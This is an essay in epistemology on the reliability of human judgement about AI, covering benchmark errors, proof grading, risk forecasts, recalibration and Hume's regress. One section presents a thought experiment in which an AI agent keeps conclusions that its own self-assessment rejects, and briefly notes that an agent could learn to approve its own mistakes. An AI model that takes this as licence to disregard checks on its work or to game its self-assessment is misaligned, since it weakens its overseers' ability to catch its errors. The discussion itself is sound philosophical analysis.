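# The limits of human judgement in evaluating advanced AI, and the objection that doubting it is self-undermining

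## What the argument from unreliable judgement says

People judge artificial intelligence at almost every stage of its development. They rate its answers, write the tests that measure it, check its proofs and estimate the harm it may do. The argument from unreliable judgement holds that people do some of this badly, and that anyone who learns this should change how confident they are in the resulting conclusions. A common reply is that the argument defeats itself, because it uses human reasoning to conclude that human reasoning is untrustworthy. Both the argument and the reply are older than AI and belong to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief.

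The argument has three steps:

1. Human reasoning on questions of kind K is unreliable.
2. Conclusion C rests on human reasoning about a question of kind K.
3. So confidence in C should change.

Step 3 uses "change" rather than "fall" because errors can run in either direction. How large the change should be is a separate question, and one rule is that people should match their confidence to their expected reliability. The steps don't imply that C is false, and a person could accept all three and still think C more likely than not. The argument depends mostly on what K stands for. If K is "long proofs in algebraic geometry", the argument is modest and somebody could test it, but if K is "any question at all", it casts doubt on every belief, including steps 1 and 2.

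The objection starts from the fact that steps 1 and 2 also rely on human judgement. Somebody compared human verdicts with the right answers, or noticed a bias, and drew an inference. Sterpetti, in *Are Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Really Self-Defeating?*, summarises a version that Helen De Cruz and her co-authors direct at attempts to discredit human beliefs by their evolutionary origin. If such attempts show that human arguments lack justification, the attempts lack it too, since they are human arguments.

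### Where people judge AI, and two examples

Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers from a model and then train the model towards the preferred ones, so a rater who mistakes a fluent error for a good answer helps to produce more fluent errors. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, need an answer key, and the people who usually write it make mistakes. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) records that a review of FrontierMath, a set of 350 expert-level mathematics problems, found errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the set, then revised 135 problems and removed 12. A full mathematical proof can't be checked against an answer key, so experts have to read it. Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so governments that want a numerical estimate turn to forecasters.

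Forecasts of catastrophe are a real example of the argument. Suppose someone estimates a 10% chance that AI will drive humanity extinct within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask where such a number could come from. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to base an estimate on. Physics helps estimate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median forecasting expert gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. In the numbered steps, K is questions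 about unprecedented catastrophes and C is the 10% estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should not rely on numbers like C.

The objection applies to one claim Narayanan and Kapoor make, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction). A reader who commented on the essay asked whether uncertainty doesn't weaken the claims on both sides. That criticism is fair, because this claim is itself a judgement about existential risk. The objection is weaker against their main claim, because a person can notice that an estimate has no method behind it without having a better one.

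A grader might read a proof that she could not have written, find no gap, and mark it correct. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems from their own unpublished research, produced a roughly similar case in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) posted its model's attempts at the ten problems and at first thought the attempt at problem 2 was likely to be correct. It changed its view after the project's official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that it then judged the attempt incorrect. Such mistakes are easy to make because, as *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out, one wrong intermediate claim can leave every later step locally valid, with no visible sign of the error.

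But mathematicians exposed the mistake, so anyone who concludes from the episode that people can't judge such proofs is relying on people who judged one. The natural answer is that the two groups faced different tasks. The mathematicians who exposed the mistake had written the problem and already had a solution, and showing that one step fails is easier than confirming that every step holds. If that answer works, K was too broad as first stated.

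### Reliability needs a class of questions

Reliability here means how often a way of forming beliefs gives true ones on a stated class of questions. Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, gives a rough definition for whole faculties, on which memory, perception or reason is reliable if the great bulk of what it delivers is true. That is too coarse for the present argument, because how often someone is right depends on which questions are counted, and the same person can be nearly always right on one class and nearly always wrong on another.

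A small data set shows why a claim that someone's judgement is reliable must name the class of cases it covers. In First Proof's second round, two or three mathematicians refereed the proofs that AI systems submitted. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of those proofs, of which 13 were flawed and 3 correct. A grader who marked every proof "flawed" without reading it would be right 81% of the time. He would be right about all the flawed proofs and wrong about all the correct ones. Even the 81% depends on the researchers' decision to discard all the work of a fourth system because its proofs contained so many errors. Keeping that work would probably have raised the grader's score, even though he graded in the same way.

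The claim that human reasoning is unreliable is also too vague on its own. It could mean that people misjudge long proofs, long-range forecasts, or which of two chatbot answers is true, and evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

### Evidence about the question and evidence about the reasoner

A doctor reads a patient's test results and diagnoses an embolism, a blockage in a blood vessel. Then someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* takes this case from the philosopher David Christensen.

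The test results and the symptoms are *first-order evidence*: they bear directly on the question being asked, which is what is wrong with the patient. The missing sleep is *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about whether one's reasoning on the question was sound. It has no connection with the patient's blood vessels. Even so, most people would expect the doctor to lose some confidence and check her work. (One fact can do both jobs. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, has a detective's assistant remark that the evidence points to the butler. The remark is about what the evidence shows, but it may also be some evidence against the butler, if the assistant would not have made it without believing him guilty.)

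A *defeater* is a reason that takes away the justification for a belief. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. Suppose a doctor believes, based on a laboratory result, that her patient has an embolism. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, such as a scan showing that the patient's vessels are clear. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the grounds for the belief do not support it, such as the laboratory's admission that it swapped two patients' samples. The patient may still have an embolism, but the doctor has lost her reason for thinking so.

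The missing sleep is more like the swapped samples than the scan, since it isn't evidence against the embolism itself. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* sets out some differences. After learning of an ordinary undercutter, such as the swapped samples, a person can still see that she responded properly to the evidence she had, whereas higher-order evidence, such as the missing sleep, makes her doubt whether that evidence ever supported her conclusion and whether she read it correctly. Higher-order evidence is also personal. The swapped samples undermine the diagnosis for every doctor who used them, but her missing sleep gives a well-rested colleague who reached the same diagnosis from the same results no reason to doubt it. In the argument about AI, if the weakness lies in how people in general reason about questions of kind K, no human is in the rested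 colleague's position.

The difference between rebutting and undercutting is unusually clear in mathematics, where a counterexample rebuts a theorem but a gap in the proof only undercuts belief in it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) includes case studies in which the proof-checking tool OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints released by OpenAI. OpenAI's internal reviewers had missed the mistakes, which outside experts confirmed. The main conclusions survived revision, so the reviewers were, as far as anyone can tell, right about the main results even though they had been wrong about the proofs.

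### Sweeping doubt, limited doubt and self-refutation

*Limited doubt* concerns human reasoning on some class of questions or by some method. *Sweeping doubt* concerns all human reasoning, including the reasoning that led to the doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this difference in scope with Socrates and Descartes. Socrates doubted that he knew what virtue was, but not that he could find out. Descartes set out to rid himself of all his beliefs at once by attacking their sources, beginning with the senses. Limited doubt can still cover a lot of ground. *Can Skepticism Be Refuted?*, by Vogel and Fumerton, describes "local" sceptics who may reject all knowledge of the future, for example, or of other minds.

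Machuca's *Global Evolutionary Arguments* considers a sweeping version. On this argument, natural selection shaped how people form beliefs, but it favours only survival and reproduction, which false beliefs can serve as well as true ones. We are therefore not justified in believing that our ways of forming beliefs are reliable. This conclusion undercuts our confidence in those beliefs but leaves open that most of them are true. The problem is that people discovered evolution and checked the inference using the same faculties that the conclusion puts in doubt.

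Critics call arguments like this self-refuting. Machuca reports that the philosopher Richard Fumerton distinguished two kinds of self-refutation in 1995. An argument is *formally* self-refuting if its conclusion contradicts its premises, or makes sense only if one rejects that conclusion. It is *epistemically* self-refuting if the truth of its conclusion would mean that nobody has any justification for accepting its premises.

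The sentence "No statement is true" is the clearest example of the formal fault. It must be false, because if it were true, it would itself be a true statement. "Human reasoning is unreliable", however, could be true. If everyone reasoned badly, the sentence would be true no matter who said it, even a bad reasoner who reached it by luck. The evolutionary argument instead undermines its own support. If its conclusion is right, nobody has good grounds for its premises, so the argument gives nobody good grounds for its conclusion. Machuca therefore classes it as epistemically self-refuting.

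People who say that doubting human judgement is self-refuting can often justify only this weaker version of the charge, that the argument for doubt removes its own support. That doesn't show that the argument's conclusion is false, let alone that human reasoning is reliable.

### What to ask of any instance

Anyone assessing the argument in a particular case has to ask how much of human judgement it puts in doubt, what evidence supports that doubt, and in which direction the errors would tend.

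The width of K matters because a doubter needs something left to reason with. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, observes that a person can test one sense by relying on the others, such as sight by hearing, but that someone who sets aside all the senses at once has nothing left to test them with. Doubting how well people grade research-level proofs doesn't call into question counting and elementary logic, which are most of what one needs to tally graders' mistakes. The argument undermines itself if steps 1 and 2 fall inside K, which can happen even when K looks small. For example, *Meta-Philosophical Skepticism* (2025) discusses the view that philosophical beliefs are unjustified, and a straightforward objection is that this view is itself a piece of philosophy.

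Vavova distinguishes two principles about when a person must give up a belief. The first requires it when she has no good independent reason to think the belief true, and the second when she has good reason to think it mistaken. The first sounds reasonable but demands far too much. There is no reason to trust perception that doesn't itself rely on perception, so she would have to give up every belief about the physical world. The second calls for doubt only when there is evidence of error. The flawed answer keys in FrontierMath clearly meet that standard, but the case against AI risk estimates meets it only in part. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that there are no grounds for trusting the estimates, because there are no comparable events, no theory and no usable track record. The spread of the forecasts is positive evidence of error, since estimates that differ by a factor of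 a hundred can't all be close to the truth, though it doesn't show which of them are wrong.

People most often skip the question of whether errors in judgement lean one way. If the errors scatter evenly, learning about them should make a person less sure of her estimate without changing it. If they lean one way, she should adjust her estimate the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risk estimates lean high, partly because people who believe in AI's power are the ones who go to work on it, and people who worry about it may be more inclined to take up forecasting. In a footnote, they mention reasons to expect underestimates, but they find these less persuasive and set them aside because, in their view, those who want restrictive policies carry the burden of proof. That may be a sound rule for policy, but it isn't evidence of whether the true figure is above or below the published one.

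Track records won't show whose judgement is better either. In one thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability, and a rival reports the same probabilities except that it gives 1% whenever the true figure is lower. Under logarithmic scoring, a standard way of marking forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the rival was worse.

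In OpenAI's two cases involving proofs, reviewers accepted flawed work. This is weak evidence that graders are generally too lenient, because an accepted proof attracts further readers who may find its flaw, while a sound proof that was wrongly rejected seldom gets a second reading.

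## How doubt about a reasoner changes confidence in a conclusion

The doctor who hasn't slept for 36 hours should lose some confidence in her diagnosis, but it is harder to say how much, or why her sleep should matter at all. In another standard case, the reasoner's reliability is known. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She calculates from her gauges and maps that she does, and she is right. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the person feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get them right only half the time.

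The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds its entry on higher-order evidence around this case. Aisha would be reckless to fly on over the Pacific as if nothing had happened, so it seems she must become less confident. But her readings still support the conclusion that she has enough fuel, and her altitude doesn't change how much is in the tank.

### The recalibration rule

Someone who knows that her thermometer reads five degrees high subtracts five degrees. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, in *Second Guessing*, proposes that people correct their confidence in much the same way. If the claims a person makes with confidence x prove true at rate y, she should change her confidence in them from x to y.

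Roush's example is an eyewitness who is 95% sure that John is the murderer, because his face is fixed in her memory. She then learns that, according to psychologists, confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. If, say, witnesses who are 95% sure are right 70% of the time, then under the rule she should now be 70% sure that it was John.

In symbols, P(q) is the witness's confidence in a claim q, and PR(q | P(q) = x) is the objective probability of q given that she believes it to degree x. The rule is then:

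P_new(q) = P_old(q | P_old(q) = x and PR(q | P_old(q) = x) = y) = y

Roush derives this from the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, which most philosophers already accept. It requires people to match their confidence to what they take the objective probability to be. Someone who knows only that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, for example, should be 70% confident that the next toss will land heads. In the same way, if the witness is 95% sure that John did it, and research on eyewitnesses indicates that what she is 95% sure of has a 70% chance of being true, then the objective probability that he did it is 70%, as far as she can tell, and she should be 70% confident.

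The rule conflicts with a principle that sounds almost undeniable: a person who finds she is 95% confident of something should be 95% confident of it. Roush accepts a restricted version, under which merely noticing how confident one is gives no reason to change that confidence. She rejects the unrestricted version, under which the witness should stay at 95% whatever else she learns about witnesses.

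Recalibration can also raise confidence. If the claims a cautious person makes with 60% confidence prove true 80% of the time, she should raise her confidence to 80%. The original evidence still matters, because it determines the initial confidence that the rule corrects. A *calibration curve* plots how often claims prove true against the confidence with which someone makes them, and the size and direction of the correction can vary along the curve. The witness's original evidence made her 95% sure, so she has to read the curve at 95%. A witness who had been 60% sure might need no correction.

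The rule requires a track record for the right class of claims, which is usually the hard part. The witness could count herself among all eyewitnesses, those who saw a crime at close range, or those who were frightened at the time, and these groups may well have different rates of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt notes that calibration curves vary with personality, professional skill and circumstances, and that nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of their own. The witness can still use a rough estimate. If she thinks it equally likely that witnesses like her are right 70% and 90% of the time, she should settle on 80%. If she has no idea how often people are right about questions of this kind, she can't apply the rule.

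Critics often complain that rules of this kind treat good and bad reasoners alike. Suppose Anton and Ana study the same evidence. Anton correctly concludes that q is true, and Ana wrongly concludes that it is false. Both then learn that people in their condition get such questions right 60% of the time. A simple calibration rule leaves Anton 60% confident that q is true and Ana 60% confident that it is false, and it counts them as equally rational. The philosophers Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz therefore proposed that both should be 60% confident of whatever the evidence actually supports. This gives the right answer for Ana, but she can't use it, because she thinks the evidence supports q being false and the 60% figure doesn't reveal her mistake. Roush's rule starts from what the person actually concluded, so Ana can follow it, although it leaves her on the wrong side of the question.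 That seems acceptable, because she can learn from a known error rate how often she goes wrong, but not whether she is wrong this time.

### Three answers to a misleading warning

Suppose Aisha's oxygen is in fact normal and her calculation was sound, but she has good reason to doubt it because of the altimeter. Should she still lose confidence in it? Philosophers have given three main answers.

David Christensen thinks that she should, because the warning, though misleading, defeats her justification for believing that she has enough fuel. The best argument for this is that if she were free to keep the belief, she could use it to dismiss the warning. She could reason that the evidence supports having enough fuel, that she concluded exactly that, and that the altitude therefore can't have affected her. After ten such flights she could count ten correct calculations out of ten and declare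 herself immune to hypoxia. But she would have checked each calculation only by trusting that same calculation, and a pilot who was badly short of oxygen could compile an equally perfect record. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and almost nobody thinks it is a good way to find out whether one is reliable.

Christensen rules it out with a principle called Independence. When a person assesses a challenge to one of her beliefs, she must not rely on the reasoning that the challenge calls into question. Aisha may use the altimeter, what she knows about hypoxia, and the reading from an oxygen sensor clipped to her finger, but not the fuel calculation. Exactly what the principle excludes is hard to say, because some facts about the disputed reasoning are plainly relevant, such as whether it was a kind of calculation she often gets wrong. Christensen and others also apply the principle to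 disagreement, where it supports conciliationism, the view that disagreement with an equally competent person should lower one's confidence.

Independence requires Aisha to set aside good evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this creates a conflict. Suppose her readings logically entail that she has enough fuel. They still entail it after she has looked at the altimeter. A rational person believes what her evidence entails, so Aisha should believe that she has enough fuel, but on Christensen's view she should suspend judgement. Christensen accepts that no response open to her is fully rational, though he thinks losing confidence is the best of them.

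Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that a further problem arises if the rule "believe what your evidence supports" has an exception for people who have reason to think themselves impaired. A pilot might also be too short of oxygen to apply the amended rule properly, which would call for another exception, and so on. Either the exceptions never end or there is some rule that no doubt about the reasoner can override, in which case it isn't clear why the original rule couldn't have that status.

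Michael Titelbaum thinks that correct reasoning should prevail. He starts from the premise that a rational person never falls into *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing something while also believing that one is not justified in believing it. This premise alone shows that Aisha can't rationally keep both her belief about the fuel and the judgement that it is unjustified, but not which she should give up. Titelbaum adds that a mistake about what rationality requires is a failure of rationality. Since the readings do support having enough fuel, her mistake would be to judge that they don't. On this view, no one ever has to disregard good evidence. But Aisha can't use the view as a guide, because a pilot who had got the calculation wrong would feel just as clear-headed and would take the same advice as permission to carry on.

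Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson think that Aisha may keep both attitudes. She can be confident, because of her readings, that she has enough fuel, and also believe, because of her altitude, that the readings may well not support this. This view is called *level-splitting*. It takes account of all her evidence, and Weatherson gives a good reason for it: a rule of reasoning doesn't stop applying to someone just because she has evidence that she has broken it.

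Akrasia does look reasonable in some cases. Chloe is looking at an unmarked clock with only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. It points to 20 past. She can't make out the exact minute, so she should be most confident of 20 and a little less confident of 19 and 21. But if the hand were really at 19 or 21, she ought to be less confident of 20 than she is. So she can work out that her confidence in 20 is certainly not too low and may well be too high, even though it is the confidence she ought to have. Several philosophers, including Horowitz, accept akrasia here.

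Horowitz rejects it in the pilot's case because it would permit bootstrapping and some very odd reasoning. If Aisha believes that she has enough fuel and that her evidence doesn't support this, she has to conclude that her belief is true only by luck. If she also suspects that hypoxia made her keep the belief, she should be glad of the hypoxia, since without it she would have reasoned properly and reached the wrong answer.

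Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that something is wrong with a pilot who ignores the altimeter, though she thinks the pilot's belief about the fuel may still be justified. She criticises the disposition to keep beliefs in the face of credible warnings, because people who do this go wrong more often than people who give them up. It would be better still to give up a belief only when the warning is accurate, but she thinks people can't normally manage this, because they would have to sense an error they had failed to detect.

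In practice, Lasonen-Aarnio and Christensen would both fault Aisha for flying on. Miriam Schoenfield probably has the most helpful explanation of why it is tempting to give two answers about the pilot. Someone who always runs late and has to leave the house at 10:30 should plan to leave at 10. Planning to leave at 10:30 would be better only if she were sure to follow the plan perfectly. Similarly, "believe whatever the evidence supports" is the best plan for a person who will carry it out perfectly, but someone who knows she may not is better off planning to lose confidence when she has reason to think herself impaired.

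### When a reliable warning should not settle the matter

The case for always deferring to credible warnings depends on Lasonen-Aarnio's claim that people can't tell the accurate ones from the misleading ones. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that this claim could be false of some AI agents. He imagines an agent that inspects some software and finds, by sound reasoning, a way for an attacker to run forbidden commands. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify a particular mistake. The part of the agent that assesses its own work accepts the warning. One obvious design, which Agolli calls the veto, is to make the agent withdraw every conclusion that its self-assessment rejects.

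He argues against the veto with a worked example. Suppose 1,000 of the agent's conclusions have each drawn a warning, and 100 of them rest on sound reasoning and 900 on unsound. The agent has an internal signal that is usually present when its reasoning was sound, and it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. The self-assessment can't use this signal and approves only conclusions that pass a separate check.

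| Internal signal | Self-assessment's check | Sound conclusions | Unsound conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Passed | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Failed | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Passed | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Failed | 3 | 836 |

The agent gains one point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses one point for each unsound one. It scores 0 if it drops every conclusion and minus 800 if it keeps them all. If it follows its signal, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones and scores 50.

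The self-assessment is correct about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but the veto makes a difference only for the 101 that the agent would keep and the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong about most of these, since 57 are sound and 44 are unsound. Discarding them all lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37.

This can happen because the disagreements are not a random sample. In 874 of the self-assessment's 920 correct verdicts, the agent would have done the same thing anyway. Those 874 verdicts are almost no evidence of whether the agent or the self-assessment is right when the two differ. The arithmetic would be the same for a human checker, so a checker's general reliability is a poor guide to how often it is right when it overrules somebody.

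The example also shows how the recalibration rule depends on the choice of reference class. Someone who knew only that a conclusion had drawn a warning would give it a 10% chance of resting on sound reasoning. Someone who also knew that the agent had kept it, and that the check had failed, would give it 57 in 101, or about 56%. The second figure uses the better reference class. Agolli points out that it also avoids bootstrapping, provided that somebody measured how often the conclusions the agent keeps are sound by comparing them with the facts rather than by trusting the agent.

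When only one warned conclusion in ten is sound, and the two kinds of mistake matter equally, a signal is worth following only if it is more than nine times as likely to accompany sound reasoning as unsound. Agolli gives his agent a signal that is 19 times as likely. When half of the warned conclusions are sound, as with the pilots, following any signal that favours sound reasoning would be better than dropping every conclusion. None of this helps Aisha, because hypoxia leaves people feeling clear-headed. She would feel about as sure of her calculation if she had done it badly.

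Instead of the veto, Agolli proposes a principle he calls Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the conclusion deserves scrutiny, but the agent need not withdraw it automatically. Before letting the self-assessment force withdrawals, a designer should have evidence that this makes the agent better at telling which of the conclusions it would otherwise keep rest on sound reasoning.

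In the example, the agent does better by checking the conclusions that its self-assessment disputed. Suppose that it reports its conclusions to others, with the same scoring as before, and that verifying a conclusion takes 0.2 points off its score and always exposes unsound reasoning. If it reports the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked, it gains 57 points for the sound ones and loses 44 for the unsound ones, scoring 13. If it verifies them all first, it still gains the 57 points but loses only 20.2, scoring 36.8. Verifying the 39 conclusions that the self-assessment approved would lower the score for those from 37 to 30.2. The self-assessment is therefore useful for deciding which conclusions to check, even though using it to decide which to drop would lower the score.

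A conflict between a conclusion and a self-assessment doesn't show which is right. Agolli also describes an auditing agent that decides a company has paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent's self-assessment correctly rejects this conclusion, and the agent is wrong to keep it. From the outside, this conflict looks the same as the one in the software case, so rewarding only agreement between conclusions and self-assessments could produce an agent that reasons better or one that has learned to approve its own mistakes.

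Agolli made up the numbers, and he acknowledges that nobody has shown any existing system to work this way. In one experiment he cites, a classifier that read a language model's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. This suggests that a model's internal states can contain information about its errors that its stated judgements leave out. But the experiment measured whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. The evidence for people is even weaker, so the general advice to take credible warnings seriously still holds. However, we can't infer that a critic who is usually right is also usually right when we disagree.

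### Hume's regress

The judgement that one's reasoning is 70% reliable is itself a piece of reasoning, so it could be wrong too. David Hume thought that repeating this doubt would eventually destroy every belief. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, reconstruct his argument from a short passage in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (book 1, part 4, section 1). A person begins with a strong but uncertain belief. The belief weakens when she reflects that the faculty which produced it is fallible. Hume says it weakens again when she reflects that her assessment of that faculty is also fallible. Since there is always another assessment to doubt, he concludes that none of the belief can remain in the end: "No finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated in infinitum".

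Roush and colleagues find three gaps in this argument, which they call the problems of relevance, quantity and direction.

The problem of quantity is that the sentence just quoted is false. If every reflection removes 10% of the remaining confidence, 20 reflections leave 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12% of the original, and the remainder does approach zero. But if the first reflection removes 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and each later loss is half the one before, the remaining fraction is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on. This never falls below about 0.81, so even an endless series of doubts would remove less than a fifth of the original confidence. Hume gives no reason to expect the loss to stay at a fixed percentage. Admitting that one is fallible means admitting some error, but it leaves open how much. Creationists make a similar mistake when, as Roush notes, they argue from the fallibility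 of science that their views have an equal right to be taught.

A more fundamental problem is that we can't infer the direction of an error from the mere possibility of one. A person whose reasoning is faulty may be too confident or not confident enough. When she goes on to doubt her assessment of her own reasoning, that assessment may have been too harsh or too generous. Hume assumes at every step that it was too generous, but fallibility alone doesn't support this assumption.

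Roush and colleagues show that he can't rely on a general rule that anyone who notices a weakness in her reasoning should be less sure of its result, because the rule would work against him. Her second doubt reduced her confidence in the original belief. If the third doubt makes her less sure of that reduction, she should regain a little of that confidence. Further doubts would then alternately lower and raise her confidence, and nobody could say where it would end up without knowing the size of each doubt.

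Hume's argument has some force when a belief is very strong. Someone who is 95% sure can be underconfident by at most five percentage points, so if she is badly wrong about how confident to be, she is probably too confident. But this reason for lowering her confidence weakens as she approaches the middle of the scale, and it can't justify going all the way to zero.

The problem of relevance is to explain why doubt about an assessment of an assessment should affect the original belief. Roush and colleagues model the connection in three ways, and in each the belief can disappear but doesn't have to.

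They begin with the idea that doubts pile up as a growing conjunction. The probability that X is true, and that one reasoned well about X, and that one assessed that reasoning well, shrinks as the list gets longer, which may be what Hume had in mind. But the probability of the whole list is not the probability of X. A coin's chance of landing heads stays the same however many other coins one adds to the bet. To connect the doubts to X, one has to say how likely X would be if the reasoning were good and how likely if it were bad. With R for "I reasoned well about X", the probability axioms then give:

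P(X) = P(X | R) × P(R) + P(X | not R) × P(not R)

In their first example, someone is 90% confident of X. She comes to think there is a 20% chance that she reasoned badly, in which case X is only 60% likely. Her confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.84. In their second example, someone is 80% confident of X and comes to think there is a 30% chance that she reasoned badly. But she thinks her mistakes tend to make her too cautious, so X is 95% likely if she did reason badly. Her confidence in X rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.85, even though she now trusts her reasoning less.

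Further doubts change P(R). If the first person reflects again and decides she was too hard on herself, she might put the chance of bad reasoning at 10%, which brings her confidence back up to 0.87. If she decides she was too easy on herself and puts it at 30%, her confidence drops to 0.81. As long as the figures of 90% and 60% stay fixed, her confidence must lie between them. Even if she became certain that she had reasoned badly, she would still be 60% confident of X. To go lower, she would need some reason beyond her doubt about R to think that the 60% was too high.

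Another way to model the regress is with confidence intervals. Suppose a person is 95% sure that the objective probability of X lies between 0.80 and 0.85. On reflection she doubts those endpoints and widens the range, but then she doubts the new endpoints too. If the widening never slows down enough, she ends up knowing only that the probability lies between 0 and 1. This is probably closer to what Hume meant by the extinction of belief than a confidence of zero, since someone who gives X no chance is certain that it is false. But the widening may well slow down. If the first reflection moves each endpoint outward by 0.02, and each later one by half as much as the last, the range never grows beyond 0.76 to 0.89. She might also discover that her original range was too wide, in which case she would narrow it.

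The last model applies the recalibration rule repeatedly. The eyewitness has already gone from 95% to 70%. Suppose she now learns that people who correct themselves after reading about eyewitness errors tend to overcorrect, and that the claims they end up holding with 70% confidence are true 80% of the time. She should raise her confidence to 80%. If she had instead learned that such people correct too little, and that these claims are true only 60% of the time, she should have lowered it to 60%. Each correction gives her an ordinary degree of confidence in the original claim, so she can see how every new doubt bears on that claim and never has to think about doubts about doubts. Roush and colleagues add that if she keeps receiving good enough evidence about her reliability, repeated recalibration will bring her confidence to the true probability.

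They admit that the model is less secure for mathematics. The probability axioms require full confidence in every mathematical truth, so a mathematician who doubts a correct proof violates them. Recalibration could still guide her, because it responds to evidence about how she came to believe the theorem. If she had accepted it on the word of a supposed expert who turned out to be an impostor, she could lower her confidence. But nobody has yet proved that repeated corrections of this kind lead to the truth.

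Roush and colleagues argue that these models don't require exact figures and that a rough range will often do. They are replying to the possible objection that the models require more information than any real doubter has. The doubter does, however, need some idea of the direction of the error. If she has no idea whether she has been too confident or too cautious, she has no reason to raise or lower her confidence, and the regress stops there.

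Roush and colleagues' models also avoid a contradiction in an earlier reconstruction by the philosopher John Vickers. His rule was that a person who holds a claim with confidence p, and accepts the general statement "my reason is weak", should hold the claim with confidence below p. The rule fails when the claim is that statement itself. Given that her reason is weak, the probability that her reason is weak is 1, which can't be less than p. Roush and colleagues tie each assessment to the reasoning behind one particular claim, so their models contain no general statement about the weakness of reason that could apply to itself.

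## Whether doubt about all human reasoning refutes itself

Hume's doubter weakened her beliefs one at a time, but a person can also doubt all human reasoning at once. Since antiquity, the usual reply has been that this doubt refutes itself. Greek philosophers called this reply *peritropē*, a turning of the tables. Plato used it against Protagoras, who taught that every opinion is true for the person who holds it. Plato answered that most people think Protagoras is mistaken, so by his own teaching Protagoras has to admit that they are right.

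Later philosophers made a similar argument against sceptics who denied that proof exists. If a sceptic offers no proof of this, nobody has to believe him, and if he does offer one, then proof exists. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician who recorded the sceptics' arguments around AD 200, replied that an argument against proof may cancel itself along with all the others. He compared it to a purgative drug, which leaves the body with whatever it drives out, and to a man who climbs a ladder and then kicks it over. The ladder comparison may not hold, because the man is still at the top after he kicks the ladder over, while an argument that has cancelled itself may not have established anything.

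### The evolutionary argument, premise by premise

The best-known modern case is the evolutionary argument, which Machuca breaks into four steps:

1. Evolution by natural selection shaped the processes by which people form beliefs.
2. Natural selection favours only survival and reproduction.
3. False beliefs can serve survival and reproduction as well as true ones.
4. So the belief that these processes are reliable is unjustified.

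The first premise comes from biology. To accept it, a person has to trust the eyesight of the people who dug up the fossils, the memory and honesty of those who reported them, and a long inference from present traces to past events. The second premise is part of the same theory and simplifies it slightly by leaving out chance, which also changes populations. Including chance gives little support to the view that human faculties are reliable, since chance doesn't favour true beliefs either.

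Most critics attack the third premise. Some false beliefs are useful, since an animal that takes every rustle in the grass for a leopard will be wrong nearly every time but may live longer for it. It is much harder to believe that an animal could do just as well if it were wrong about most things, including where to find water and which animals are dangerous. The word "can" in premise 3 hides this difference. If the premise means only that false beliefs sometimes help, it is true but gives little support to step 4. If it means that selection generally favours true beliefs no more than false ones, it supports step 4 but needs considerable defence. The philosopher Stephen Stich took a position in between, that selection doesn't guarantee reliable ways of forming beliefs, even if it often favours them. Machuca concludes that nobody is justified in believing that our ways of forming beliefs are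 reliable without some other reason to.

Anyone who accepts step 4 loses her grounds for believing the three premises, even if they are all true, so the argument is self-refuting in Fumerton's epistemic sense. She also loses her grounds for inferring step 4 from them. Even if she got the premises from an infallible source, she would still have to judge for herself that step 4 follows, and according to step 4 she has no justification for trusting that judgement.

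### Plantinga's argument and the loop

Alvin Plantinga made an argument of this kind into an attack on naturalism, which is roughly the view that there is no God or anything like God. He asks about a conditional probability:

P(R | N & E & C)

The question is how likely it is that human cognitive faculties are reliable (R) if naturalism is true (N), the faculties evolved by natural selection (E), and a description of the faculties people have and the sorts of beliefs they produce is accurate (C). This may differ from how likely R is given everything one believes.

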